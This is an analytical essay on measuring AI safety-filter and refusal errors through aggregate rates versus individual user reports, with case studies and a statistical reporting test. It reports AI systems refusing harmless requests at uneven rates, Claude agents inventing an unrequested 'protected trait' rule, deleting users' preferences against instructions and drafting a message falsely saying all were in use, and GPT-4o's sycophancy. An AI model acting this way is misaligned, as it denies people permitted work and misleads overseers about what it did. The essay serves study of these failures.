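Critics of aggregate statistics argue that a low average can conceal severe harm to a few users. A good example is Fable 5's hidden safeguard, which limited the model's help with building advanced AI without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate, from the model's technical documentation, that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

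If all organisations were equally active, 0.1% of them would send 0.1% of the traffic. The safeguard would then affect

0.03% / 0.1% = 30%

of their requests. Since the estimate says *fewer* than 0.1%, the true share could be higher. With 0.05% of organisations, it would be 60%. On the other hand, organisations that build AI models may use Claude far more than average. If they sent ten times as many requests as a typical customer, the share would fall from 30% to 3%.

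None of these percentages is a false positive rate, because Anthropic presumably meant to limit some of the affected requests. But they show that a customer can learn little from the 0.03% figure about whether the product will work for them. The calculation is possible only because Anthropic also published a second aggregate figure, the share of organisations affected. Individual reports would have been little help, because the safeguard was invisible.

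The first Constitutional Classifiers are a smaller example. Besides the general sample, Sharma and colleagues tested them on 1,000 chemistry requests from WildChat. The model refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38-percentage-point rise in general traffic. The researchers treated these requests as benign, but they selected them with a prompt that checked only whether the conversation sought chemistry information, so a few may have been harmful. Still, someone who mostly asks about chemistry would have had harmless requests blocked much more often than the average user.

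### Breaking the rate down by group and topic

Defenders of aggregate statistics can reply that the chemistry figure is itself an aggregate. The remedy for a misleading average is a separate rate for each topic and group of users. Several studies have calculated such rates and found that errors are unevenly distributed.

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) tested five automated moderation systems on about 570,000 texts. The researchers labelled texts by the groups they concerned, such as women, LGBT people or non-Christian religions. For systems that return a yes-or-no flag, they divided the false positive rate for texts about a group by the rate for all texts. A ratio of 2 means the system wrongly flags texts about that group at twice the overall rate. For systems that return a score, they compared the median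 scores of acceptable texts instead.

| Moderation system | Worst-affected group in online comments | Worst-affected group in longer texts, mainly film and TV summaries |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (flags) | Non-Christian, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Anthropic (flags) | White, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |
| Llama Guard (flags) | White, 2.33 | Non-Christian, 2.35 |
| Google (scores) | Non-Christian, 1.20 | Non-Christian, 3.58 |
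| Jigsaw (scores) | LGBT, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |

The system listed under Anthropic was Claude prompted to act as a moderator, so its results do not measure the classifiers that guard Claude. This system wrongly flagged 8% of the acceptable longer texts overall, but about 25% of those about men.

That result may have more to do with violent plots than with men. Proebsting and colleagues counted a film summary as acceptable if the film was rated PG-13 or below, and such films can contain shootings. When they read a sample of the wrongly flagged longer texts, they found that violence was the most common theme for every system except Llama Guard. A company could reasonably object that its policy on violence is stricter than the film industry's. Google's ratio has a different problem because its system scores text for topics that include religion and health. A high score for a text about Islam may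 therefore correctly identify its topic rather than mark it as harmful.

A more controlled test used short phrases that differed only in the identity term, such as "hug gay" and "hug male", so any difference in the results must come from the term. OpenAI's flags had a ratio of 3.59 for LGBT terms and 1.83 for straight ones, but zero or close to it for every other group. OpenAI had trained its system on phrases of this kind, and the training seems to have worked for most groups but failed for sexual orientation. In the larger study, the systems also tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm and texts about sexual orientation as sexual. An overall false positive rate would not have shown these differences, which an engineer needs to know about to fix the problem.

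Models' own refusals are uneven as well. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts without the hate. The task is harmless, but the models refused or added a lecture in roughly 3% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. For each target category, the researchers divided its share of the false refusals by its share of all posts. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender and sex.

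So if posts about nationality made up 10% of the requests, they would make up about 16% of the false refusals. Toxicity may explain part of this gap, because the models were more likely to refuse toxic posts and the ratio doesn't adjust for that. The false refusal rate also depended on language, falling from 11.78% to 1.09% when Im and colleagues translated English posts into Chinese, had the model rewrite them and translated the results back.

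Both of these studies sort texts by subject, whereas *Framing the Narrative* (2026) varied the apparent user by giving models short biographies of imaginary users along with prompts on political topics. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of these prompts overall but 72% of those about abortion. It refused 26% when the imaginary user was conservative, and the gap between the ideologies with the highest and lowest refusal rates was 14 points. Llama 4 Scout refused conservatives 13% of the time and liberals 3%. These figures count all refusals, some of which may have been appropriate. But if a model answers a question for one user and refuses the same question for another, at least one of the two responses is hard to defend.

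These studies all used prepared texts or imaginary users, so they show that filters and models can be uneven but not how many real people are affected. A developer could measure this from production traffic, but it would have to know which group each user belongs to. Most users never tell a chatbot their politics or religion, and collecting that information to check for fairness would create a privacy risk. Tamkin and colleagues designed Clio not to support analysis by geography for similar reasons. Differences between topics are easier to measure, because the text usually reveals the topic.

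Measuring the false positive rate for a small group of conversations also requires a large sample. To estimate a rate of about 3.4% to within one percentage point, a developer needs roughly 1,260 harmless conversations on the topic. If the topic accounts for one conversation in a thousand, a simple random sample would need about 1.3 million conversations to include that many. The developer can instead search its logs for the topic and sample only those conversations, but only if someone has already thought to check that topic.

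## The case for individual reports

People who prefer individual reports (one person's account of one error) argue mainly that users run into errors while doing their own work, so they don't have to think of a topic to check.

They also value the context that a report can include. Suppose a woman who answers calls at a poison centre asks a chatbot how much of a common weedkiller would kill a toddler, and a filter blocks the question. A reviewer who found the question in a random sample would see only her words and might reasonably think the block was correct. In a report, she can explain that a frightened parent was on the phone and that toxicology handbooks print the answer. She probably also knows better than the reviewer which questions are routine in her job. But someone planning a poisoning could tell the same story, and the developer usually has no easy way to check it.

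Reports can also reveal errors that a random sample would probably miss. If a filter wrongly blocks one conversation in 100,000, a sample of 5,000 conversations has only about a 5% chance of containing one of these errors. On a site with a million conversations a day, about ten people a day would encounter the error. If one in ten reported it, the developer would receive about one report a day, though someone would still have to notice it among all the others.

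### How users audit an algorithm

In an algorithm audit, researchers query a system repeatedly and infer from its outputs how it works and whom it might harm. Audits have uncovered harmful behaviour in search engines, hiring software and computer vision, according to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022). *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) introduced its title term for the process in which ordinary users detect, try to understand and question a system's problematic behaviour during daily use.

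In a well-known example from 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic cropping of photo previews seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. They tested this without seeing the code, by posting tall images with one face at each end, swapping the faces and comparing the crops. Twitter had tested the feature for bias before release and found none. It later measured a modest racial bias and stopped cropping photos that way.

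Shen and colleagues use several real cases to argue that users can find behaviour that centrally organised audits miss, even if they don't understand the algorithm. These cases show that everyday auditing sometimes works, but they don't show how often users themselves raise false alarms, because an audit that found nothing would rarely become well known.

The method partly suits wrongful refusals, because a programmer whose question gets blocked can remove the word "exploit" and resend it to see whether the filter lets it through. But auditing a safety filter is riskier than auditing photo previews, because ten rewordings of a blocked security question look much like an attempt to get around the filter. OpenAI, for instance, restricts API customers whose traffic looks suspicious often enough, so a user who keeps testing the filter could lose access.

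A user's audit helps a developer most when it includes a transcript of the whole conversation and the model's version and settings. An engineer can then reproduce the block and delete one sentence at a time until the block disappears, which identifies the text that triggered it. After the repair, the engineer can keep the transcript as a test for every later version of the filter. Other people can repeat these steps and dispute the result. A flag rate, such as 0.05%, doesn't include the text needed for any of these steps.

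Reproducing a refusal that the model itself wrote takes more attempts, because a model may answer a question once and refuse it the next time. If it refuses 30% of the time, a single rerun has a 70% chance of producing no refusal. With ten independent reruns, the chance of seeing no refusal falls to 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The reruns also give a rough refusal rate for that request, but not for other users' requests.

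Users' accounts can also cover what happens after a block. In *"I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy"* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues at the University of Chicago analysed the moderation policies of 14 consumer websites that offer generative AI, along with Reddit discussions in which users described moderation that had worked or failed. The policies covered moderation broadly but usually lacked detail on how it worked in practice and how users could appeal. Users on Reddit gave many examples of filters stopping malicious content, but they were often frustrated by failures of moderation and by poor support afterwards. These discussions cannot show how common such failures are among all users, but they do show that users who were wrongly blocked often got poor support as well, which a developer's flag rate would not include.

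### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 is probably the clearest case of users noticing a problem that a developer's tests had missed, although it did not concern refusals. On April 25, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. It even endorsed harmful statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Users posted examples within days. On April 29, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had restored an earlier version and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

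OpenAI published a longer account on May 2, with the results of its checks before the release.

| Check | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, run without live users | Results generally looked good |
| A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of real users | They seemed to like it |
| Expert testers, who tried the model by hand | Some thought that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy |
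| A release test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but hadn't built a test for it. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the testers' impressions. That is easier to see afterwards, since a company that held back every update that felt slightly off to someone would release very few.

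OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra signal in training the update. In its second account, it explained that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift that users' posts later exposed. The clicks were also among the measures in the A/B test, along with the time users spent, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research. A click recorded whether someone liked an answer, whereas people who posted a conversation could point out that ChatGPT had praised a terrible idea.

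This case supports the claim that a detailed report can reveal an error nobody measured. It does not show that public complaints alone caused the withdrawal, because OpenAI was also watching internal signals after the release. Sycophancy was also easy to notice because it affected conversations on almost any subject and outsiders could recognise it from a screenshot. A filter that wrongly blocks questions about one veterinary drug would produce far fewer posts, and most readers couldn't judge whether the block was a mistake.

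### The decline in Claude's answers in 2025

A few months later, in August 2025, some of Anthropic's users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. The company's tests had again failed to catch the fault. The users' posts ranged from general grumbling to detailed bug reports, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints about declining Claude code* (2025). One Reddit user complained that Claude had ignored its own plan and ruined the code. The Decoder's own developers also had trouble.

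Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the decline to three separate bugs, none of which involved a safety filter. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. Another inserted stray characters, such as Thai or Chinese text in an English answer. The third affected how the system chose the next word, and sometimes made it exclude the most likely one.

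The routing bug at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server during the period. Some users were affected much more than others, because after one request went to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too. The small average rate hid a serious problem for a minority of users, as critics of aggregate statistics would predict.

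Anthropic gave several reasons for its slow diagnosis. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports did not suggest a single cause.

Privacy rules delayed the work further by limiting when engineers could read users' conversations, particularly those that nobody had submitted as feedback. This is a strong practical argument for individual reports. The company already had the failed conversations on its servers, but when a user sent one in, engineers could examine it.

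Anthropic told The Decoder that user feedback had helped it identify and prioritise the faults. According to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), it had found the root causes and put fixes in place by September 12. That was more than a month after the first complaints, so the reports showed fairly early that something was wrong but did not lead quickly to the causes. Some users had guessed that Anthropic was deliberately limiting performance or using a cheaper, compressed version of the model. Anthropic denied that it ever reduced quality because of demand, and neither guess matched the three bugs it found.

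Similar complaints a year earlier led to no confirmed bugs. In August 2024, many people agreed with a Reddit post claiming that Claude had become "dumbed down". Alex Albert of Anthropic replied that an investigation had found no widespread issues and that the company had changed neither the model nor the system that runs it, according to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* (2024). He asked users to click thumbs-down on anything specific or replicable. The Decoder suggested that users' expectations may have risen, or that they may have noticed the normal randomness in a model's answers. From the complaints alone, a reader would have had trouble telling whether the 2024 or the 2025 set would lead to confirmed bugs.

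The company's denials are not conclusive either. In April 2026, Anthropic admitted that engineering mistakes had caused a month-long decline in Claude Code. It had first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, had supported her complaint about the decline with an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files.

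Records on that scale let a customer compare Claude's work before and after a suspected change, which is much harder to do from memory. But they describe only one customer's work, and they don't reveal the developer's reasons. Many users suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude to save money or computing power for newer models, but their evidence could not show why Claude had changed. Anthropic told Axios that it had changed Claude Code's default level of reasoning but denied that a shortage of computing power was the cause (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026).

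### The sabotage claims of November 2026

In late November 2026, several developers accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes their posts in detail, though the site is partisan. A developer known as Astropulse, who makes models for generating pixel art, posted two sets of images. A model that Claude had helped him build still produced broken characters after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Gemini 4 Neon, a new Google model, produced clean ones after 4,000. He also accused Claude of ignoring his instructions and withholding high-resolution examples from the training data.

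The most detailed complaint came from Jake Kozloski, the head of Keeper, an AI matchmaking company. Keeper had used Claude to work on a model that predicts whom its members will find attractive. Kozloski posted a timeline and four redacted exhibits. An engineer had assembled the timeline from Claude's logs, the company's messages and its code history, and Neon had summarised it.

According to Kozloski, Keeper's machine-learning lead asked on October 20 to keep every stated preference unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within about 90 minutes, one of Claude's helper agents had labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside, and another had added skin tone. Two days later, Claude assured an engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later, an agent fixing the code deleted them, even though a reviewing agent had recommended leaving the decision to a human.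 On November 19, Claude drafted a message telling the lead that every preference was in use.

Keeper estimated that 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences completely. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who wanted "light skin and blue eyes" lost the preference for blue eyes too.

Because Kozloski shared the records as well as his accusation, other people could check his story and correct part of it. He had claimed that Claude changed the rules "silently". He invited an outsider known online as Crémieux to examine the logs, and Crémieux found that Claude had told the engineer that the fix dropped those preferences and had noted it in one line of the code review summary. Kozloski replied that no human read every line at a company that ships about a million lines a week, and that nobody had requested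 the rule.

His evidence for a second accusation was much weaker. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that he claimed Claude had also deliberately spoiled a model for estimating IQ, but that he had not released the logs for it.

#### Asking another model to look for sabotage

Kozloski's suspicion began with an audit by Neon. When asked about his wording, he said he had simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. Another developer, known as Wappy, asked Neon to find where Claude Opus had added "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense". Neon classified 142 of 413 code changes as "security theater".

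A prompt that names the suspected crime and the suspect makes a guilty verdict more likely whatever the code contains. Suppose that the chance of sabotage in a given project is 1%. Suppose also that an auditing model reports sabotage in 90% of the projects that contain it and, because of the leading prompt, in 60% of those that don't. Among projects with a positive verdict, the share with real sabotage is

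(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) = 1.5%.

The audit has barely changed the odds. If a neutral prompt cut the rate of wrong verdicts from 60% to 5%, a positive verdict would raise the probability to about 15%. These figures are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones by giving Neon the same prompt with human-written code, or with Neon's own code under Claude's name.

An audit can still help find something to investigate. Neon led Kozloski to real code that dropped members' preferences. But the evidence that the code dropped them is the code itself, the logs and the tests, which would be just as good if he had found them by chance.

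Astropulse's comparison has a different weakness. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic objected that the test was not side by side, because Neon had started from Claude's existing work. Neon may have benefited from Claude's code, or from mistakes Astropulse had already found. Arbus asked for the session IDs, and Astropulse said he was collecting material to send.

#### Anthropic's explanation and Claude's apologies

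Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. He blamed some of the reported behaviour on "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it made for itself during a long task. He wrote that Anthropic had seen this in several models and in its own work. He recommended asking Claude to review and remove such rules, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, a Ukrainian-language summary of a TechCrunch report.

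Overcaution fits Keeper's timeline fairly well. One agent invented a restriction, and later agents treated it as settled. The same rule also discarded preferences that mentioned freckles or other features the model didn't track, which looks more like clumsy programming than ideology. But the label "protected trait" suggests that Claude was applying some idea about discrimination, which it could have picked up from Anthropic's training without anyone intending sabotage. Kozloski and Arbus therefore agree on much of what happened and disagree mainly about what to call it and where it came from.

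Users also had some reason to distrust the denial. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in June researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" over the model's hidden limits. Arbus confirmed that the hidden limits had operated for two days. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had restricted some research abilities in the later Fable 5.2, but he distinguished this from disrupting users' work. The June limits covered subjects such as the training of large language models and the design of AI chips, which have little to do with a dating app's preferences. Those limits make it more plausible that Anthropic would covertly weaken Claude's answers, but they aren't evidence that it did so at Keeper.

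Some users tried to settle the matter by asking Claude. One pressed it about the Keeper story until it agreed that the episode had been sabotage, though it also said it couldn't tell whether there was a motive. Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, complained that Claude models admitted their mistakes when challenged but did not explain them.

RBC-Ukraine reported that Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, objected on his blog that questioning a model about its behaviour proves nothing. He argued that the model almost always apologises after a session goes badly, even if it made the right decision. If Claude apologises about equally often whether or not it has done something wrong, an apology doesn't change the probability of sabotage. The GPT-4o episode had already shown how readily a chatbot can agree with a user's view. The Claude that discussed Keeper was also presumably working from the user's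 description, since it had no obvious access to Keeper's logs. Logs from the original session are better evidence because they record what the agents wrote at the time, though they may not reveal why a model acted as it did.

Kozloski's exhibits are good evidence that code Claude co-wrote dropped preferences that Keeper had wanted to keep. To find the cause, someone would have to rerun the task many times with different instructions or models and see when the rule reappears. Estimating how often Claude does this would require examining sessions from customers who never complained. We can't estimate it from the November posts, because they reached the public through social media, which spreads startling stories more readily than dull ones. We also can't use Wappy's 142 changes out of 413, because they come from one project and from a model he had told to look for nonsense.

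## The case for adding individual reports together

One complaint about a wrongful refusal can help an engineer find a fault, but several hundred about the same system may also show which users the fault affects most and whether it is getting worse. In their position paper *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, first released in 2025, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue for collecting reports for this purpose. They call the approach aggregated individual reporting.

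### What counts as aggregated individual reporting

Under this definition, people affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and acts when the combined reports meet some condition, for example by withdrawing an update.

The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity. A developer can change its own filter and knows when it last did so, but it can also ignore the results. An outside body has little information beyond the reports, though it can take them to the press or to court.

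Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. They explain why several well-known projects don't meet the definition.

| Existing system | What it does | Why it falls outside the definition |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident databases | Collect mostly news events involving any AI system | Counting such events doesn't describe how one system behaves |
| Bug bounties | Reward people who find faults | Staff usually resolve each report separately |
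| Clio | Groups a batch of Claude conversations by topic | Nobody submitted the conversations as examples of a problem |
| LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots | Collects users' preferences between models | It ranks models and doesn't examine one model's faults in detail |

Clio's exclusion is the most debatable, because Anthropic used it to find specific false alarms, such as those about CVs. Dai and colleagues consider Clio complementary to their proposal. Unlike a report, Clio's data don't include a user's judgement that something went wrong.

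A thumbs-down button could meet the first part of the definition. To meet the rest, a developer might group the clicks by topic each week and commit in advance to reviewing its rules for any topic whose share of complaints doubles.

Dai and colleagues argue that combined reports are harder to dismiss than separate stories. They compare OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its sycophantic GPT-4o update with its response to Reddit threads about people who seemed to develop "spiritual delusions" through long use of ChatGPT. They suggest that likes and retweets on Twitter crudely added up the complaints about sycophancy, while the Reddit threads remained a set of personal stories. They acknowledge that the delusions were probably harder to fix. That may explain most of the difference, because OpenAI could undo the update by restoring an earlier version.

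Two projects that deliberately collected data are better examples. Mozilla's RegretsReporter, a browser extension, collected reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. The study found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for them and that non-English speakers fared worst. FairFare collected pay records from rideshare drivers, and its statistics helped the drivers organise and contributed to legislation. But both projects set out to measure something specific, so they don't show that an open-ended reporting system would reveal unexpected problems.

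### The vaccine database VAERS

The proposal is modeled on the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US health agencies, the CDC and the FDA, run jointly. Patients can report suspected side effects voluntarily, while manufacturers and healthcare professionals must file some reports. One report of a heart problem after a vaccination proves little, since people also develop heart problems for other reasons. VAERS staff therefore look for side effects that appear unusually often in reports about a particular vaccine, and investigate further when they find one.

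Dai and colleagues contrast this with the complaint database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. This may help the person who complained, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from analysing the complaints together. Academics have found worrying trends in the same data, so the complaints were usable.

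The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) has some advantages that a database of wrongful refusals would lack. Doctors can diagnose myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, whatever the patient thinks caused it, whereas people may disagree about whether a refusal was wrong. Health agencies also know roughly how many people of each age and sex received a vaccine. Nobody has to report a chatbot's refusal, so a refusals database would depend entirely on volunteers.

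### Testing whether a group files too many reports

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, provide a statistical test for such a database. The administrator first lists the groups to check and finds each group's share of the whole population, such as all users of a chatbot. This is the reference share, μ⁰. The group's long-run share of reports is μ. The administrator also chooses a factor, β, for how much over-representation to tolerate. For each group, the test compares two hypotheses:

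H₀: μ < β × μ⁰ (the group is not over-represented by more than β)

H₁: μ > β × μ⁰ (it is)

Reports arrive one at a time, and the administrator will want to check them often. With ordinary statistical tests, frequent checks make false discoveries more likely. If the administrator tests each month's reports separately, with a 5% chance of a false discovery each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Checking many groups raises that chance further.

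One of the paper's solutions treats the test as a series of bets. Suppose life scientists are 2% of a chatbot's users, and a gambler with $1 bets that they file more than 2% of the reports (so β = 1). In a simple version with a fixed stake, each report from a life scientist multiplies the gambler's money by 1.98, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.98. If life scientists really file 2% of reports, the bet is fair, because

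0.02 × 1.98 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 1.

If the bets are fair, the chance that the gambler's $1 ever grows to $200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the game lasts. This follows from a theorem called Ville's inequality. The administrator can therefore check after every report and raise an alarm when the money reaches $200. With ten groups and a separate gambler for each, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10/200, or 5%. The paper's version also adjusts the stake after each report to detect real differences sooner.

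#### Twenty reports from life scientists

Suppose that life scientists file 20 of the first 200 reports, when their 2% share of users would lead us to expect four. The gambler then has

1.98²⁰ × 0.98¹⁸⁰ ≈ $22,600,

far more than the $200 needed for an alarm. If their reports had arrived evenly, one in every ten, the alarm would have come with the eleventh, about halfway through.

The observed share is five times the expected one, but 200 reports are too few to establish a factor of five. If the administrator repeats the calculation with β = 2, the gambler ends with about $450, still enough for an alarm. With β = 3, the total is only about $8. The reports are therefore good evidence that life scientists file more than twice their expected share, but weaker evidence for any higher multiple.

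The reports also don't show that the filter treats life scientists worse than other users. A system might have a million users, 20,000 of them life scientists, and wrongly refuse 10,000 people once each. Two very different situations would then produce the same 200 reports.

| | Life scientists meet more refusals | Life scientists report more often |
|---|---|---|
| Life scientists wrongly refused | 1,000 (5%) | 200 (1%) |
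| Share of them who report it | 2% | 10% |
| Reports from life scientists | 20 | 20 |
| Other users wrongly refused | 9,000 (0.9%) | 9,800 (1%) |
| Share of them who report it | 2% | 1.8% |
| Reports from other users | 180 | 180 |

In the second situation, life scientists are refused no more often than other users, but they report refusals five times as often as the average affected user, perhaps because they more easily recognise when a biology question has been blocked by mistake or because they need the answer for work.

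Dai and colleagues allow for this with a second factor, *b*. They assume that a group's ratio of reports to harmful events is at most *b* times the average ratio. If the group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, its risk of harm is then at least β/*b* times the average. In their example, β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, so the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. For the life scientists, *b* is 5, so even a firmly established β of 5 would give a lower bound of 5/5 = 1, which is no evidence of extra refusals.

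An administrator who thinks reporting rates could vary fivefold and wants to detect a risk 20% above average should therefore set β at 6. Life scientists would then trigger an alarm only if they filed more than 12% of reports, so their 10% would not. But administrators cannot tell from the reports alone whether *b* is 1.25 or 5, so they need other data to estimate reporting rates.

The reference share may also be wrong. If life scientists send five times as many requests as the average user, they account for 10% of requests, and 20 of 200 reports is what we would expect from their usage. For a filter, a group's share of requests is usually a better reference than its share of users.

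#### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues applied the test to the actual sequence of VAERS reports about myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided recipients into 29 groups by age and sex and accepted a 10% chance of any false alarm. Three versions of the test, with β between 2 and 3, all flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after between 34 and 111 reports. The alarm would have come between late February and late April 2021. Researchers later confirmed that young men were the group most at risk.

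The result is encouraging, but Dai and colleagues already knew which side effect to look for. They suggest that doctors' case studies in early 2021 could have prompted an administrator to examine myocarditis. They also had to estimate the reference shares for combinations of age and sex, because the government published the age and sex figures separately.

Their second trial used 2019 mortgage data covering about 183,000 applicants. They defined harm as denying a loan to an applicant with a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No reporting system existed, so they simulated different reporting patterns. Harmed applicants were the most likely to report in one pattern and the least likely in another.

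With β at 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after 403 to 638 reports on average, and the groups it flagged had about 1.65 to 1.7 times the average risk. With β at 1.8, the first alarm came after about 4,600 to 16,400 reports. It came soonest when the people with the weakest claims reported most, so a quick alarm does not necessarily indicate severe harm. A chatbot's administrator could face the same problem if the most aggrieved users are those whose requests really broke the rules.

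The test also takes longer to flag a small group than a large one that is over-represented by the same factor. Users of an obscure veterinary drug could file five times their share of reports for months before there were enough reports for the test to flag them.

### The count in Claude Code's issue tracker

Claude Code's public issue tracker provides a real count for testing this reasoning. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises an article in The Register, reports over 30 complaints in April 2026 about seemingly harmless work being blocked, after a steep rise since October 2025. The Register reportedly counted two or three a month in mid-2025, though SC Media doesn't repeat that figure. If that figure is right, complaints grew at least tenfold in less than a year.

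That growth could have several causes, because the number of valid complaints is a product of four quantities:

complaints = users × harmless requests per user × false positive rate × reporting rate

A rise from 2.5 complaints a month to 30 is a twelvefold increase. This would happen with no change in the filter if there were four times as many users, each sending twice as many requests and reporting errors 1.5 times as often. It would also happen if the number of users tripled, their usage and reporting stayed the same, and the filter was wrong four times as often.

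#### How much user growth could explain

Claude Code became available to the general public in May 2025, so the low count in mid-2025 comes from the product's first months. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that weekly active users had doubled since January 1. On its own, that doubling would raise 2.5 complaints a month to five.

For user growth to explain all 30 complaints, the number of users would have had to grow another sixfold, either in the second half of 2025 or between the announcement and the end of April. Anthropic's figures imply that the number of users doubled in under two months in early 2026. At that pace, sixfold growth takes about five months, and roughly eight months were available. User growth could explain the whole rise, but only if the pace of early 2026 was typical. If the number of users grew tenfold in total, we would expect 25 complaints, and chance would produce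 30 or more about 18% of the time.

Anthropic does not publish the number of weekly users, according to Amplifying, a site that tracks the use of coding tools. The site instead follows measures such as weekly downloads and code changes that carry Claude's signature. Its estimate of signed changes fell by 47.7% in one week in August 2026, so these measures may be too unstable to establish the number of users.

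#### Changes in the filter and in reporting

The filter did change in April, when Opus 4.7 came out with new safeguards that automatically block high-risk cybersecurity requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* (2026). The new model may have added to April's count, but it was released on April 16 and can't explain why complaints had been rising since October. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on April 6 that Claude Code was blocking security researchers, and mentioned a GitHub issue from April 5.

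Users may also have become more likely to report. In *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month*, Hernanz (2026) writes that coding agents have made it easier to file detailed reports about Next.js, a popular web framework, and have greatly increased the number to review. Claude Code users already have a coding agent open when a block occurs. Some were probably also more inclined to complain that spring because of the unrelated engineering mistakes, which Anthropic finished fixing on April 20.

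The count also mixes different problems. SC Media's examples include refusals of prompts in Russian, flags on cybersecurity lessons, and blocks on customers whose approved exemption didn't work through the API. An engineer would need to separate these before looking for a trend, since the exemption failures may be unrelated to how the filter classifies requests.

Issue trackers also contain many entries that aren't separate faults. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) started with 3,536 closed bug reports from Claude Code's tracker and kept 2,343 after removing duplicates, obsolete issues, tests, and reports caused by users' own mistakes. Removing duplicates made sense for a study of distinct bugs, but when reports are aggregated, a duplicate from a second user is the evidence an administrator wants. Only repeat reports from the same person should be removed.

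#### Which denominator would settle it

Complaints per user could rise without the filter getting worse, because each user may have sent more requests. Anthropic could correct for growth in both users and requests per user by publishing the monthly number of requests to Claude Code, but complaints per request could still rise because users reported a larger share of wrongful blocks. Only the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks, would show whether the filter had become worse. Anthropic could estimate this rate each month from its logs and a labelled sample of blocks, without any complaints.

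If Anthropic published only each model's share of requests, outsiders could still apply Dai and colleagues' test with models as the groups, but only if the reports named the model. Suppose Opus 4.7 handled 30% of requests in the second half of April but drew 70% of the complaints about blocks. It would be over-represented by a factor of 2.3, however fast Claude Code was growing overall. If people were at most 1.5 times as likely as average to report a wrongful block when the new model made it, the model's risk of wrongly blocking a request would be at least 1.5 times the average.

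Some users can make a comparison without a denominator. In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported working on an internal software project with Opus 4.6 for several weeks without trouble, then having every action blocked after switching to Opus 4.7. The user and the project were the same, so growth in the number of users can't explain the change. Another Cursor user reported the same total failure in *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*. But a filter that was merely too strict would probably have let some requests through, so the cause may be something Cursor added to each request, or a technical fault.

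### Unreliable reports and developers who don't act

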